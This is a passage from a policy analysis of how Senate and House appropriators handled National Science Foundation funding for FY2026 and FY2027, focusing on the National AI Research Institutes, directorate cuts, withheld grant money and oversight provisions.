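The Senate Appropriations Committee rejected the overall cut in July 2025 and recommended $9.0 billion, with flat funding for R&RA. It explained its choices in *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025). The committee was willing to overrule NSF on individual programs. It refused to let NSF close one of LIGO's two gravitational-wave detectors, opposed shorter observing hours at a solar telescope in Hawaii, and wrote that it was "dismayed" by canceled research placements for undergraduates.

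It did nothing similar for the AI institutes. In the paragraph on AI, it praised NSF's investments and asked for better AI training for researchers, with outreach to community colleges and historically Black colleges. The paragraph's only funding instruction was the general requirement to fund AI research at no less than the FY2024 level.

The committee gave no dollar figure for that level. The most likely figure is the $635.65 million in NSF's FY2024 plan, and if so, the floor was too low to protect much. NSF's plan for FY2025 was already $965.18 million, so the agency could have cut AI research by a third and still complied. The president's request was about $20 million above the floor, so NSF could have made the full cut it proposed to the institutes without going against the Senate's wishes on AI.

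### Programs that the committee did name

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a useful comparison. This NSF-led program gives researchers access to computing power, data and models, and it was still a pilot in 2025. The committee named the pilot and gave it $30 million, more than half of what NSF had planned for all its AI institutes in FY2024. It also told NSF to brief the committee, within 90 days of the act, on the pilot's progress, the needs of a full-scale version and its future cost. NSF could still have spent the $30 million elsewhere, but it would have had to explain why at the briefing.

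The committee set the same kind of floor for quantum research as for AI, but it also set aside $185 million of that money for a general research program and $50 million for research centers. The $50 million figure probably comes from the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018, which, according to the National Science Foundation, authorized up to five centers at up to $10 million each per year. Those authorizations ended with FY2023, but the committee could still use the figure. The law behind the AI institutes has no such figure, which may be one reason the committee left the institutes out.

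Quantum institutes also receive larger awards. NSF is putting more than $290 million into eight of them, an average of about $36 million each, compared with about $20 million for an AI institute. The Senate is only partly responsible for this funding, because the Trump administration ranks quantum research alongside AI as NSF's top priority.

The mathematics institutes are the closest parallel, since they are also a network of university centers. The committee told NSF to keep supporting them but named no amount. The Senate could have included similar language for the AI institutes without committing any money.

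The omission may also have weakened a procedural protection for the institutes. Section 505 of the bill requires NSF to notify the appropriations committees 30 days before it moves more than $500,000 or 5% of the money, whichever is less, from one program to another. The committee measures such a move against Congress's instructions or, where Congress gave none, against the president's request. The baseline for the institutes was therefore the request's $40.88 million, unless negotiators supplied a different figure in the final agreement. With that baseline, NSF could cut the institutes by 22% without notifying anyone.

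The committee knew that it had trouble tracking NSF's choices. The law required NSF to submit a spending plan for FY2025 within 45 days, and the committee complained that NSF had failed to provide a substantive one. In response, it reduced NSF's freedom to transfer money between accounts. This doesn't affect how NSF divides money within R&RA, including how much the institutes get.

### What NSF did with the FY2026 money

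Congress passed the final bill in January 2026 with $8.75 billion for NSF, $250 million less than the Senate bill and $1.75 billion more than the House bill.

According to Widder, the negotiators also told NSF to divide R&RA fairly among its research directorates and to cut none of them by more than 5% from its FY2024 level. This protected the institutes more than the AI floor did, because their money comes from the directorates, and computing is a major contributor. The Senate's own AI floor should also have applied, unless the final statement contradicted it.

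NSF did not keep to the 5% limit. Widder compared its current FY2026 plan with FY2024, two years in which R&RA was the same size:

| Part of R&RA | Change from FY2024 to FY2026 |
|---|---|
| TIP | +46% |
| Six older research directorates together | –16% |
| Social sciences | –40% |
| Biology | –27% |
| Geosciences | –22% |
| Engineering | –17% |

The six older directorates, which include computing, lost $860 million in total, and each had its budget cut by more than 5%. TIP gained $283 million. Most of the rest went to polar programs, administrative support and a budget line for activities that cut across NSF.

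The computing directorate had less money to divide between the institutes and ordinary grants, but these figures don't show what happened to the institutes. NSF could have protected them while cutting ordinary grants in the same directorates, and AI was one of its stated priorities.

NSF also left a large part of its R&RA account unspent. In September, with nine days left in the fiscal year, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported that the agency was more than a billion dollars behind on grants. In October, the *New York Times* put the amount withheld at $1.4 billion, about a fifth of the account, according to Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). That is about 16 times the estimated yearly cost of 22 AI institutes.

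Some of this money may still go to AI. NSF had put $1 billion into a central account, mostly for a program of "major research challenges" in fields such as advanced materials and AI, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Nature*. R&RA money stays available for two years, so NSF can commit what is left of the FY2026 appropriation until the end of September 2027, with little say from Congress over what it funds.

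In the same article, NSF staff said they could no longer make most awards in yearly installments. NSF now usually pays a new award in full at the start, and it has been paying off the balances of older ones. If NSF applies this policy to the institutes, existing ones that receive their full $20 million will no longer depend on later spending bills. New ones will be harder to start, because each would take $20 million from a single year's budget instead of $4 million. A round of five would cost as much in its first year as the existing network does.

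NSF has been building other programs that could compete with the institutes for AI money. One is a set of hubs that will work with state and local governments to give researchers more computing power. Another is X-Labs, a $1.5 billion TIP initiative that pays teams $10 million to $50 million a year for meeting agreed milestones. At the low end, one X-Labs team costs as much per year as two or three AI institutes. Widder found no mention of X-Labs in the FY2026 appropriation.

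### The FY2027 bills

In April 2026 the administration again proposed a deep cut to the National Science Foundation (NSF). The request was for $3,963.15 million in ordinary yearly funding, 55% below FY2026, plus a separate $900 million for an Antarctic research ship. It included $655.23 million for AI, the same amount as a year earlier. That would be 32% less than NSF had planned for FY2025, but AI's share of the ordinary budget would grow from about 11% to 17%.

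NSF said it expected to spend almost $200 million on all its research centers in FY2027, listing the AI institutes first. The money would also fund the quantum institutes, a network of materials research centers and others. The AI institutes thus remained part of the administration's plans, but in a much smaller agency. Widder reports that the request would reduce the share of grant proposals NSF funds from 19% to 7%.

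House appropriators supported a smaller cut of 20%, to $7 billion. The Senate committee, which did not publish its draft until 12 November, proposed an increase of about $80 million, or 0.9%, to about $8.83 billion. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) calls the increase "modest", and it would probably be smaller than inflation.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary by the committee's Republican majority, mentions AI once in connection with NSF, saying that NSF funding will keep the country at the forefront of fields including quantum science, AI and advanced manufacturing. A summary this short is unlikely to list individual programs, so it is weak evidence about how the committee's full statement treats the institutes.

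The Senate did respond to NSF's conduct in FY2026. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an advocacy group's analysis, reports that the committee criticized the administration for ignoring the limit on cuts to directorates and required NSF to announce grant competitions on time. The announcement requirements could matter to the institutes because NSF had no competition for new institutes open in September 2026. The committee also rejected the administration's plan to close the social sciences directorate. The House bill has fewer such protections and gives NSF more discretion.

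A continuing resolution that expires on 11 December 2026 is funding NSF until Congress agrees on a final bill. Senate appropriators announced a bipartisan deal on the resolution in early August. According to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026), Senator Patty Murray regretted that it did not restrict "pocket rescissions", in which a president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress can refuse.

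The deal did pause a proposed White House rule on federal grants. The rule would have given political appointees control over science funding, according to Kovac in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*. That could have weakened outside experts' role in choosing AI institutes. The Senate's full-year draft does not include the pause, the Stand Up for Science Foundation found, although it would stop the White House from lowering the rates at which universities recover overhead costs. In mid-November, negotiators were still discussing both the funding and the protections.

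After an executive order of 29 September 2026, NSF began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website. Its *Super Intelligence* page still lists the National AI Research Institutes among the programs the agency supports.

### How well the appropriators defended NSF

In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026), Widder argues that NSF has lost standing with the White House over the past 20 years but that "the appropriations committees never stopped defending it". The best evidence is the FY2026 act, in which a Republican Congress refused a Republican president's request to cut NSF by 57%.

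The claim fits the Senate better than the House. House appropriators proposed $7 billion two years in a row, a deeper cut than any in NSF's recent history except the one the president requested. The claim also fits the years since 2025 better than those before, because appropriators have stopped deep cuts more reliably than they have provided growth. In FY2024, the president requested an increase for NSF, and Congress cut its budget by 8%.

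According to Widder's figures, NSF's FY2026 appropriation, adjusted for inflation, was almost the same as in FY2006 and about 14% below its FY2020 peak. Meanwhile, Congress repeatedly passed authorizations that gave NSF new duties without matching funding. Widder considers this the main cause of NSF's trouble, because each law required the agency to do some things that had been optional, while its budget stayed flat.

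The AI institutes are a mild example of such a duty, because the law lets NSF shrink the program when money is short. TIP is a stronger example, since Congress created it and reserved part of its budget for small businesses.

However, unfunded duties are a poor explanation for the FY2026 budget changes. No law required NSF to raise TIP's budget by 46%, and Congress had told the agency to limit the cuts elsewhere. The administration then proposed cutting TIP by 43% in FY2027, so it evidently did not feel bound to protect the directorate. NSF's leaders and the White House made those choices using the discretion that a lump-sum appropriation gives them.

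The Senate's defense of the total still mattered for the institutes. NSF could hardly have kept more than 20 of them at their usual size on the $40.88 million in the FY2026 request, less than $2 million each. But a flat budget also gradually weakens the program. The standard award was about $20 million in both 2020 and 2025, so a new institute can now afford fewer researchers than the first ones could.
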